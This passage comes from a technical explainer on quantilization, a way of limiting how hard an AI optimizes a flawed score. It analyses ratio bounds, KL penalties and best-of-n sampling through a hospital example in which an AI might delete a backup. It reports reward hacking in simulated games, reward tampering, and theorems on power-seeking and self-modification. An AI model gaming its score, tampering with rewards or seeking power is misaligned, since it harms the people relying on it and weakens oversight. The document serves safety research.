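The AI can get closer to the exact rule by drawing more commands and choosing at random among the best few. Suppose it draws 100 and picks one of the top ten. On average, 0.1 of the 100 draws will be the deletion command. Each draw that makes the top ten has a one in ten chance of being picked, so the probability of deletion is at most 1%. The limit of ten times the baseline therefore holds exactly, even though the AI never calculates a probability. The method takes a lot of computation when φ is very small, because the AI has to draw and score about a million commands to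 get even one from the best millionth.

Carey tested learned quantilizers in three simulated games. Each quantilizer imitated the top-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts, and Carey compared it with a model that imitated all the attempts and with an agent trained to maximize the score.

- In Mountain Car, the score was how far right the car was, while the true goal was to reach the finish quickly.
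- In Hopper, a one-legged robot scored points for leaning forward at the ankle, while the true goal was to keep going and cover ground.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for running up points, counted against the true result.

The maximizing agents got high scores in all three games but did badly by the true measure. The hopper, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers every time, though no theorem guaranteed this. Only the strictest quantilizer in Hopper, with φ at 1%, did much better than the imitator, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's summary that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore overstates the results.

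The results also didn't match the theory. Quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball, the only game in which the unscored part could never be positive, but it didn't. One possible reason is that Carey had only 380 recorded games of pinball, compared with 3,835 attempts at Hopper. The top 1% was therefore about four recordings for pinball and 38 for Hopper, and four games are very little for a model to learn from. Carey notes that the learned quantilizers only approximated the exact rule, so its guarantees may not apply to them.

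### The baseline has to be safe

The ratio bound multiplies the baseline risk, so it is useful only if that risk is already small. MIRI therefore stresses that the method depends strongly on the choice of baseline.

Instead of using a human's policy as the baseline, an AI could quantilize over a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. Suppose the terminal accepts 500 commands, and 50 of them would permanently destroy records. The baseline risk is then 10%, so with φ at 10%, the bound is 100% and gives no protection. Quantilizing over the engineer's policy with the same φ limits the risk to 1%. A uniform baseline also depends on how someone lists the commands. Adding 500 variants of the deletion command would raise the uniform baseline's risk from 10% to 55% but leave the engineer's risk unchanged.

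Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result about uniform baselines. They start with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can go one way and die at once, or go the other way and survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer prefers to survive in four of them, simply because two of the three outcomes require survival.

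They show that many ways of choosing have the same tendency, including quantilizing over a uniform distribution and taking the best of several uniform draws. Suppose one set of outcomes contains *n* copies of another, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the smaller set into *n* different parts of the larger one. Then, for every φ and any assignment of values to outcomes, at least *n* times as many rearrangements of those values make the quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one.

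In Pac-Man, a quantilizer with φ at one third picks the single best outcome, so it survives in four of the six arrangements. With φ at 100%, it ignores the values and has a two in three chance of surviving in each arrangement. Optimizing less doesn't remove the tendency to survive, because the uniform baseline already has it.

An AI with more power can bring about more outcomes. If the outcomes that require taking control from people contain many copies of those that don't, a quantilizer over a uniform distribution will favour taking control for most arrangements of its goal. If 999 out of 1,000 plans involve taking control, the baseline risk is 99.9%, and no choice of φ makes the ratio bound useful.

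The theorem shows that a small departure from a baseline gives no protection when the baseline itself is dangerous. It doesn't establish that an AI with a goal people would actually write down is likely to seek power, because it counts every rearrangement of the values equally, and people don't choose goals that way. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power against human interests.

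The proof only works if the baseline treats all outcomes alike, and a human baseline does not. If an engineer almost never tries to take over the hospital's network, all the ways of doing so together have very little probability under her policy, however many there are. MIRI applies the same reasoning to the worry that a limited agent might build an unlimited one. A quantilizer is unlikely to hand its work to a maximizer if people in its position rarely do so. If the engineer has a 0.01% chance of leaving a maximizing program in charge for the night, a quantilizer with φ at 10% has at most a 0.1% chance. The bound offers little protection if she does it every Friday.

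A baseline can also combine many people's behaviour, and its risk is then the average of theirs. Suppose the AI learns from a hundred engineers, of whom 99 each have a 0.1% chance of deleting the backup and one is a saboteur who is certain to delete it. The combined risk is about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the saboteur. With φ at 10%, the bound is about 11%, compared with 1% without the saboteur.

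People may also select more strongly than they realize. If the hospital's staff keep rerunning a quantilizer until it proposes something that looks impressive, each rejection is a further round of selection. When φ is 10% and they reject nine proposals out of ten, an action can be a hundred times as likely among the commands they accept as under the engineer's policy. φ is still set to 10%, but the guarantee is only as strong as it would be at 1%, which in the hospital's case allows a 10% chance of losing the backup.

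## Why a limit on average divergence does not bound traps

Developers who train language models also try to keep them near a baseline, but they usually measure the distance differently. In *reinforcement learning*, a model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, so it is a proxy and has errors. To stop the model being trained from exploiting these errors, developers subtract a penalty that grows as it moves away from the *base model*, the version before this training. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as common to many reinforcement learning methods.

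The KL divergence is an average, so an AI can keep it fairly low while making one rare disaster hundreds of thousands of times as likely.

### The average ratio and the largest ratio

As before, B(a) is the baseline's probability of action *a* and Q(a) is the AI's. The KL divergence is

KL = sum over all actions of Q(a) × ln(Q(a)/B(a))

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the AI's probability to the baseline's, weighted by how often the AI takes each action. An AI that copies the baseline has a KL divergence of zero. An action that becomes ten times as likely has a log-ratio of 2.3 nats, and one that becomes a million times as likely has a log-ratio of only 13.8 nats.

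The ratio bound limits every ratio to 1/φ. Every log-ratio is then at most ln(1/φ), so their average is too:

KL ≤ ln(1/φ)

A quantilizer's KL divergence is therefore at most 2.3 nats when φ is 10% and at most 4.6 nats when φ is 1%.

The converse fails. Suppose the baseline has a one in a million chance of entering a trap. An AI enters it half the time and otherwise acts just as the baseline would. Its KL is

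0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats

The matching ratio limit is 500, because ln 500 is also about 6.2. Under that limit, the AI could enter the trap at most 0.05% of the time, a thousand times less often.

The example is close to the worst case for a KL of 6.2. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the share of a policy's behaviour with a ratio of at least N is at most KL/(ln N − 1). With N at 500,000, this limit is 51%, and the AI in the example reaches 50%.

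Making the baseline safer helps very little because N appears inside a logarithm. A KL limit of 6.2 nats guarantees a trap risk of at most 1% only if the baseline risk is below about 10⁻²⁷². A ratio limit of 500 gives the same guarantee if the baseline risk is at most 0.002%.

### A KL limit at the hospital

An AI with a KL limit might never use it to enter a trap, so it matters what the AI would actually do. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the standard formula for the policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL:

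Q(a) is proportional to B(a) × e^(score/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and more optimization.

In the hospital's table of six commands, the quantilizer with φ at 10% has a KL of 1.96 nats. We can compare it with the highest-scoring policy that has the same KL, and consider what happens if a bug makes the counter show 1,000,000 records instead of 9,000 after the AI deletes the backup.

| Rule | Average score | Chance of deletion | Chance of deletion with the bug |
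|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, φ = 10% | 7,510 | 1% | 1% |
| KL limit of 1.96 nats | 7,620 | 5.7% | 38% |

The KL-limited AI gains about 110 records an hour and is nearly six times as likely to delete the backup. The bug doesn't change the quantilizer's choice, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking and deletion already ranked first. The KL-limited AI responds to the size of the score, so a larger error makes it use more of its permitted divergence to raise the probability of the deletion command.

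A KL limit would have to be as strict as 0.014 nats to guarantee a deletion risk of at most 1% an hour. Under that limit, the AI would average only about 4,380 records an hour, compared with the engineer's 4,001 and the quantilizer's 7,510.

Under a fixed penalty, the chance of entering a trap can also be very sensitive to β. Suppose the one-in-a-million trap scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The AI enters the trap about 2% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.05.

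### When errors in the score are heavy-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already shown that a KL penalty can fail completely when extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a threshold *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. The paper proves that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, some policy achieves it with a KL as close to zero as we like.

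The proof raises the chance of scoring above a high threshold *t* to c/t, for some constant *c*. Since these outputs score more than *t*, the average rises by about *c* or more. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the chance rose. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* grows.

Suppose the base model's chance of scoring above *t* is 1/t³, and the new policy raises it to 10/t.

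| Threshold *t* | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If the chance of scoring above *t* were e^(−t) instead, the same change would cost about 10 nats at either threshold.

Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is not, a policy can have an enormous average score while its true value is no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. A trap is worse than the wasted optimization in their theorem, because it leaves people much worse off than the base model would have. If the highest-scoring outputs also do harm, and the harm grows as fast as the score, the same small change in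 policy could reduce true value without limit.

A ratio bound doesn't make a bad score useful either. Kwa and colleagues also study an AI that samples from the base model's outputs and keeps only those above a score threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. Suppose the score's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and very high true values are much rarer than equally large errors. Average true value then falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small φ would have the same problem. The ratio bound still limits the harm for any given φ, but the hospital may gain little from taking the added risk.

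### What KL does well

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat, a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would get undeservedly high scores from the larger reward model. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, so the KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain.

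Limiting KL works much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. If the base model's errors follow a normal distribution, a KL of *d* nats can raise the average error by at most √(2d) standard deviations, so 2 nats can raise it by at most two.

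KL is also easy to compute. Developers can sample outputs from the trained model and average the log-ratios of the probabilities that it and the base model assign to each one. They can't find the largest ratio this way, because it may belong to an output that never appears in the sample. According to Beirami and colleagues, a small KL also implies that the trained model has largely kept the base model's abilities.

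This makes KL a reasonable tool for limiting ordinary errors, but the measurements are weak evidence about traps. If one output in a million leads into a trap, a sample of 16,000 has only about a 1.6% chance of including one. The errors are also probably not independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence is why earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that too much optimization reduced true quality, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, that a KL limit becomes unreliable when the base model is only a prediction of a trusted policy.

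### Best-of-n sampling and coverage

Best-of-n sampling from the base model satisfies both kinds of limit. Its largest ratio is at most *n*, and its KL is

KL ≤ ln n − (n−1)/n

For ten draws, the formula gives about 1.4 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the base model has two equally likely outputs, the KL never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many times the AI draws. The formula is nearly exact when the AI is unlikely to draw the same output twice.

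With 1,358 draws, the formula gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, the same as for the AI that entered the one-in-a-million trap half the time. But best-of-1,358 enters the trap at most 0.14% of the time, so two policies can have the same KL divergence and very different trap risks.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) studies how close this method gets to the best true reward. It compares the method with a target policy that performs well, and uses *coverage* to measure how readily the base model produces the target's outputs. Average coverage is the ratio of the target's probability to the base model's, averaged over the target's outputs. Uniform coverage is the largest such ratio. Lower numbers mean that good outputs are easier to find by sampling.

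Let C be the average coverage and *r* the reward model's typical error on the base model's outputs (the root mean square). If true reward lies between 0 and 1, then with enough draws, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

shortfall from the target ≤ C/n + r√n

The first term falls as *n* grows because the AI is more likely to draw a good output. The second term rises because of the winner's curse. The second term also follows from the ratio bound. If no output becomes more than *n* times as likely, the mean squared error grows at most *n*-fold, so its square root grows at most √n-fold. With *r* at 0.01, a hundred draws allow an average error of up to 0.1. Ten thousand draws allow an average error of up to 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

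The best choice of *n* gives a shortfall of about (Cr²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't improve on this dependence on *r* in the worst case, whereas the best possible method achieves about √(Cr²). If C is 16 and *r* is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.025 and 0.004, again leaving out constants. If uniform coverage is also low, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* comes close to the best possible rate.

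Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the better rate by penalizing the average ratio instead of the average log-ratio. It subtracts a cutoff from each score, discards outputs for which the result is negative, and multiplies each remaining output's baseline probability by the result divided by β. This multiplier grows linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, no output becomes more than 21 times as likely, compared with up to 485 million times under a KL penalty with the same β. In the earlier example, where the trap scored 1, this method would enter it about 0.002% of the time instead of 99.8%.

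Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using four reward models and up to 8,192 draws. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the base model, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised it by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured their method, because they chose the best β for it but did not tune *n* for best-of-n. None of the tests involved irreversible harm, so the results are evidence about ordinary errors in the score, not about traps.

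Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in KL when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large *n*, coverage predicted better than KL whether one of *n* draws would be correct. They were interested in rare good outputs, but an average can hide rare bad ones in the same way.

### Limits between KL and the ratio bound

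The *Rényi divergences* are a family of measures that runs from KL to the logarithm of the largest ratio. Each has an order, α, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures in place of KL. Limiting each divergence to 6.2 nats shows how much the order matters for the one-in-a-million trap.

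| Order | Highest possible chance of entering the trap |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 50% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.11% |
| Infinite (ratio bound) | 0.05% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit of any order above 1 keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, as does best-of-n with a fixed *n*. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the score closer to true quality than KL did, though some of the experiments used scores they had artificially made heavy-tailed. Their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as those in the 1/t³ example, whereas the ratio bound holds without any assumption about tails.

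Stricter limits can also prevent full use of a good score. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt and optimizes more cautiously when the tail looks heavy. This helped on average in the paper's tests, but an estimate from ordinary outputs could easily miss a single rare trap.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the ratios directly. It starts with a policy known to be safe enough, caps how many times more likely a new policy can make each action, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It uses past data to choose a cap that keeps the estimated risk below a target, and returns to the safe policy if no cap achieves this. However, the rescaling can push ratios back above the cap. If the new policy always entered the one-in-a-million trap, a cap of 500 would cut the probability of entering it to 0.05%, but rescaling would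 return it to 100%, so safety would depend on whether the data revealed the danger. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it gives the remaining probability to the next-best actions, each subject to the same limit.

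## Choosing how far to deviate: trap risk against expected gain

A hospital that uses a quantilizer has to choose φ. A smaller φ raises the AI's average score, but it also raises the limit on trap risk, ε/φ. The limit rises much faster than the score, so below some value of φ, the increase in the limit outweighs the gain in score.

### The best fraction for a bell curve

Suppose the hospital rates each hour of the migration in points. The scores of the engineer's possible commands are normally distributed around her average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Losing the backup subtracts 100 points, and her risk of losing it is still 0.1% an hour.

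The average of the top fraction φ of a normal distribution lies f(z)/φ standard deviations above the mean, where *z* is the cut-off in standard deviations and f(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there. In the worst case all the traps are in the top fraction, and the AI's expected loss is 100 × 0.1%/φ, or 0.1/φ points. Therefore

guaranteed net gain = 5 × f(z)/φ − 0.1/φ

| φ | Average of the top fraction, in standard deviations | Points gained | Highest trap risk | Guaranteed net gain in points |
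|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.2% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 7.0 | 0.5% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 8.8 | 1% | 7.8 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 10.3 | 2% | 8.3 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 13.3 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 16.8 | 100% | −83.2 |

The first row shows the engineer working alone. From 20% to 1%, the points gained almost double, while the highest trap risk grows twentyfold.

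To find the best φ, imagine lowering the cut-off slightly, so that the AI also keeps a few commands just below it. This pulls the average score down a little and also makes the traps a smaller share of what the AI keeps. If L is the loss from a trap, the two effects cancel when

average score of the kept commands − score at the cut-off = Lε/φ

Multiplying both sides by φ gives a simpler rule. The left side becomes the average amount by which the engineer's own commands exceed the cut-off, counting commands below it as zero. The right side becomes Lε, her own expected loss from traps. In the example, she loses 0.1 points an hour to traps, which puts the cut-off 8.3 points above her average and φ at about 4.8%. At the best φ, the guaranteed net gain always equals the score at the cut-off, here 8.3 points.

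Setting φ too low is much worse than setting it too high. If φ is ten times too large, at 48%, the hospital still has a guaranteed gain of 3.9 points, but if φ is ten times too small, the guarantee is a loss of 6.3 points.

The best φ depends only on the ratio of Lε to the spread of the scores. A loss of 100 points equals twenty hours' work at 5 points each, and a backup is probably worth more than that. If losing the backup means losing 1,000 points instead, the best φ rises to 31% and the guaranteed gain falls to 2.5 points. A tenfold increase in the engineer's risk has the same effect. If instead the scores are a tenth as spread out, the best φ is also 31%, but the guaranteed gain is only a quarter of a point. When the engineer's options all score about the same, the hospital has little reason to deviate from what she would do.

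Pure maximization is never the best choice here if the engineer has some risk of a trap and her average score is finite. As φ approaches zero, the top fraction contributes less to her average score, but in the worst case it still contains all of her trap risk. So below some φ, the expected loss exceeds the gain.

The hospital could instead start from the highest risk it will accept and set φ to the engineer's risk divided by that limit. If it accepts at most a 1% chance of losing the backup in an hour, φ has to be at least 10%, which is about half a point worse than the best φ.

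All these figures are for the worst case of where the traps rank. If traps are no more common among high-scoring commands than among others, the AI's risk stays at 0.1% whatever φ is, and a smaller φ always helps. The hospital gives up that extra gain for a guarantee that holds wherever the traps rank.

### When high scores are more common

Heavier tails in the scores favour a smaller φ, as long as the high scores are genuine. The same rule gives these results for three distributions with a standard deviation of 5 points:

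| Distribution of scores | Best φ | Guaranteed net gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% | 8.3 |
| Exponential | 2.0% | 14.6 |
| Power law, with the chance of exceeding *t* falling as 1/t³ | 0.64% | 22.4 |

In the last row, the AI may have up to a 16% chance of losing the backup in a single hour. This risk is acceptable under the calculation because the possible gains are so large compared with a loss of 100 points. A hospital that finds the result absurd has probably set the loss too low.

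Errors in the score raise the best φ. Suppose half of the variance in the bell-curve example's scores is random error, independent of true value. A command that scores 10 points above average then has an expected true value only 5 points above average. The best φ rises to 8.7%, and the guaranteed gain falls to 3.4 points.

The effect can be much stronger if the errors have heavy tails. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (AI Safety Camp, 2023) calculates the expected true value of an option with a given score for several kinds of error. In one family of distributions, expected true value kept rising with the score unless the errors' tails were both heavier than those of the true values and at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's.

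In another example, some options had much noisier scores than others. Expected true value was highest for options with fairly ordinary scores and fell back toward the average at very high scores. Selecting from the top would be a mistake in this case, however mildly the AI optimized. When the team combined three sources of error, the expected value rose and fell several times as the score increased.

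The report shows that an AI with correct beliefs about these errors does best by choosing the option with the highest expected true value, so it has no need to quantilize. But the team doubts that any real agent could have such beliefs, because people often have little data on the best actions. If the beliefs are only approximate, the AI is again maximizing a proxy. The team was still working on tests of whether softer optimization does better in that case.

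### What happened when researchers varied φ

Carey's experiments with three simulated games are some evidence about the choice of φ, because they compare several fractions. Carey recorded 901 attempts at Mountain Car by playing it, recorded the Hopper attempts with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. The results cover imitation and quantilizers with φ at 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, with five training runs each. (The paper's description of its methods gives a narrower range, from 12.5% to 50%.)

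In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy score rose as φ fell, as expected. It showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, so we can't learn much from those results about which φ is best. By the true measure, only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation. The people who leaned furthest forward in Hopper also tended to do well at the real task, which may be why strict selection helped.

None of the games had a rare disaster that made all later play worthless, so the results show only whether selection improves ordinary performance. The effect of selection depended on how well the proxy agreed with the true goal among the attempts people made.

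In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a similar trade-off for an agent that sometimes observes the wrong reward. They call a state corrupt if the reward the agent observes there differs from the true one. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. The robot can leave the shower, so this corrupt state isn't a trap.

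The researchers first prove that without a limit on corruption, no agent can do well in the worst case. For example, if the robot bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the cake reading is false and the shower reading is true. They then assume that at most a small share ε of states is corrupt, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that good states are common, meaning that at least a share φ of all states has a reward of 1−φ or more.

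Their quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1−φ, and stays there. At worst, every corrupt state passes this threshold and is worth nothing, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most ε/φ. Its average shortfall from perfect reward is then

shortfall ≤ 1 − (1−φ)(1−ε/φ) ≈ φ + ε/φ

The first term is the reward the agent gives up by accepting less than the best, and the second is the ratio bound. Their sum is smallest when φ is √ε. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best φ is about 3.2% and the shortfall is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward, or its best estimate of true reward, could have a shortfall close to 1.

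Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but actually gave 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, which each gave 0.9, and empty tiles, which gave 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The maximizing agent used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method.

| Agent | True reward, one goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
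|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did far better than Q-learning in most cases, but the threshold the formula gives for this grid, 0.8, did badly with one goal tile. The grid doesn't meet the assumption that good states are common. Even so, the three thresholds should behave alike, because the goal tiles and the corrupt tile are above all of them and the empty tiles are below. The rule as stated doesn't explain why true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Results also varied greatly between runs, because an agent that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing.

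This work supports the basic trade-off for false scores, but it doesn't cover traps. It assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent tries every corrupt state while exploring. The hospital's AI can't come back from the state in which the backup is gone.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

One argument against quantilization is that it gives almost the same results as limiting a maximizer to a short output. If a computer draws a long list of strategies from the baseline, about one in every 1/φ entries is in the top fraction φ, so it takes about log₂(1/φ) bits to give the position of the first one. A maximizer whose output is limited to that many bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the list, can score as well as the quantilizer.

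The reverse is also true if the baseline gives every *n*-bit program a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ. The best short program is then likely enough for a quantilizer with a similar φ to choose it, or something equally good. Critics who think restricting an AI's output doesn't make it safe conclude that quantilization doesn't either.

But the argument compares scores, not trap risks. With φ at 5%, the output is limited to about 4.3 bits, enough to pick one of 20 strategies. If those strategies are drawn from the engineer's own policy, this is best-of-20 sampling, which makes a trap at most 20 times as likely as it is under her policy. The short output is fairly safe here because the options come from her policy.

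The reverse argument fails for a human baseline, because a short program isn't necessarily one the human is likely to write. A command that wipes every server in the hospital might fit on one line, but the engineer may have less than a one in a billion chance of typing it. The fixed number of extra bits also matters, because each one halves the equivalent φ, so 30 of them divide it by about a billion. The objection is much stronger against a baseline that gives all programs of the same length the same probability, or against a very small φ. With φ at one in a million, the AI is effectively searching through a million options.

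### When the high scores are the dangerous ones

Suppose the engineer can copy more than 6,000 records in an hour only by skipping a check that protects the records. Then no φ is both useful and harmless, because every high-scoring option does damage. The ratio bound still limits the harm to 1/φ times what the engineer would cause, but the hospital needs a better way to score the options.

Even with a better score, the AI gains little if φ is too large, because it keeps many mediocre options. If φ is too small, the AI may keep only the harmful options at the very top. It can't tell from the proxy score where the harm begins, because it can't calculate true value.

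One proposed alternative is to choose among options that score within some percentage of the highest, so that the AI never picks a mediocre one. In the earlier table of six commands, deleting the backup had the top score, 9,000, and the next highest was 8,000. An AI that accepted only scores within 10% of the highest would always delete the backup. If it accepted scores within 20%, and drew in proportion to the engineer's probabilities, it would delete the backup 2% of the time. This rule sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a trap becomes, and a single badly inflated score can rule out every other option.

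Capping the score works better. Suppose the hospital gives no credit for more than 7,000 records an hour. Deleting images, pausing the search index and copying lab results then tie for the top score, and the engineer had a 15% chance of giving one of these commands. If the AI chooses among them in proportion to how likely she was to give each one, it deletes the backup 0.67% of the time, compared with 1% for the uncapped quantilizer at φ = 10% and 10% at φ = 1%. It still copies about 7,340 records an hour, compared with 7,510 for the uncapped quantilizer at φ = 10%.

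A cap is most useful if people know that the AI can reach it safely. One suggestion is to ask for very little, for example a single paperclip, and leave the AI the steel and tools to make it. People can judge that a safe method exists because they could probably work one out themselves, and many similar methods should then be safe too. The drawback is that people need to understand the task well enough to set a modest target.

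Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they think a quantilizer could give up about that much of its score and choose from a large range of winning strategies. It would have to give up much more if it could tamper with its reward signal and register an enormous score. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to be rare among possible strategies, because it may take a very deliberate sequence of actions.

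However, counting strategies can be misleading. Everitt and colleagues point out that many strategies may get their high scores from the same corrupt state, in which case choosing randomly among them achieves nothing. Their general agent avoids this by choosing among strategies that draw reward from different states, but they consider it impractical. Its guarantee is also often weak, because an agent that spends much of its time moving between states collects little reward from any one of them.

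### The temptation to lower φ

Suppose the hospital's staff reduce φ from 10% to 2% in the example with six commands. Average output rises from 7,510 to 8,050 records an hour, while the chance of deleting the backup rises from 1% to 5% an hour. If they try the new setting for ten hours, there is about a 60% chance that the backup survives and they see only the improvement. They might then reduce φ again, and at 0.1% the AI deletes the backup in the first hour.

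The staff notice the gain at once, but the added risk may stay invisible until the backup is gone. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* expresses the hope that people will be less tempted to change φ if a theory determines it, but admits that they will still be tempted to bypass the limit. This seems to be a practical problem in a company that competes on speed, and no theorem about φ removes it.

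A quantilizer might also build or modify an AI that doesn't quantilize, since the rule gives it no reason to preserve the rule. The ratio bound means it will seldom do so if the engineer seldom would, but this protection weakens as φ shrinks. If she has a 0.01% chance of leaving a maximizing program in charge for the night, an AI with φ at 0.1% could have a chance as high as 10%.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests penalizing plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer normally would. A commenter on the post claimed, without giving a proof, that quantilizers can be stable under self-modification, and referred to forthcoming work by the researcher Alex Appel.

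### When the score misses benefits

The calculation so far assumes that the score can only overstate true value. If it also misses benefits of up to *c* points, Carey's guarantee falls by a further c(1−φ)/φ. In the bell-curve example, this changes the best φ considerably:

| Largest hidden benefit | Best φ | Guaranteed net gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8.3 |
| 1 point | 33% | 3.2 |
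| 5 points | 82% | 0.4 |

If hidden benefits can be as large as 5 points, one standard deviation of the scores, the AI can guarantee hardly any improvement over the engineer. The hospital would probably gain more from adding the hidden benefits to the score than from adjusting φ.

### Calculating φ from the quality of the score

To set φ from a limit on harm, the hospital must know how much hidden harm the engineer does and how much harm the hospital can accept. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes deriving φ from a measurement of how good the AI's value estimates are.

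In this proposal, the AI has a probability distribution for the true value of each option instead of a single score. Developers test these distributions on labelled examples of ordinary behaviour held out of training. The loss on each example is large if the AI gave the true value a low probability. From these losses, developers calculate a *generalization bound*, an upper limit B on the average loss for new examples of the same kind.

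The ratio bound then limits how much worse the estimates can be on the options the AI selects. With a constant C that makes every loss non-negative,

average loss on selected options + C ≤ (B + C)/φ

The AI chooses the distribution over options with the highest worst-case average value, across all assignments of true values that satisfy this limit. A more concentrated distribution allows larger errors, so maximizing the worst case determines how much to concentrate, and nobody has to pick φ by hand. With better estimates, B is smaller and the AI can optimize harder. The best distribution is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes leaves out the top options because their estimates are too noisy. If the bound is a simple limit on the average error in the score, as in Taylor's original work, the best distribution is always a quantilizer.

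The method works well only if the bound is close to the actual loss. The post cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%, and its toy examples use an invented bound more than ten times the actual loss. If the hospital overestimated the engineer's expected loss from traps tenfold, it would set φ at 31% instead of 4.8% and give up about 3 of the 8.3 points it could have had.

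An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, and it is likely when traps are rare. A few hundred test examples will usually contain no case of an engineer deleting a backup, so the average loss can look small even if the AI's estimate for that command is badly wrong. If 300 recorded hours include no disaster, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the hourly risk is below about 1%, which would justify a φ of 31%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, which would justify a φ of 4.8%, the hospital would need about 3,000 disaster-free hours, and they would have to resemble the hours in which the AI will work.

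## Quantilizing plans of many steps

An AI working on the migration makes thousands of choices, and the hospital can apply the ratio bound to each choice separately or to the whole plan. If falling into a trap requires several unusual actions in a row, bounding each choice separately gives a much weaker guarantee.

### How the ratio grows with each step

A quantilizer that chooses each action separately can make every one of them up to 1/φ times as likely as the engineer would. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each given what came before. Over T steps, therefore,

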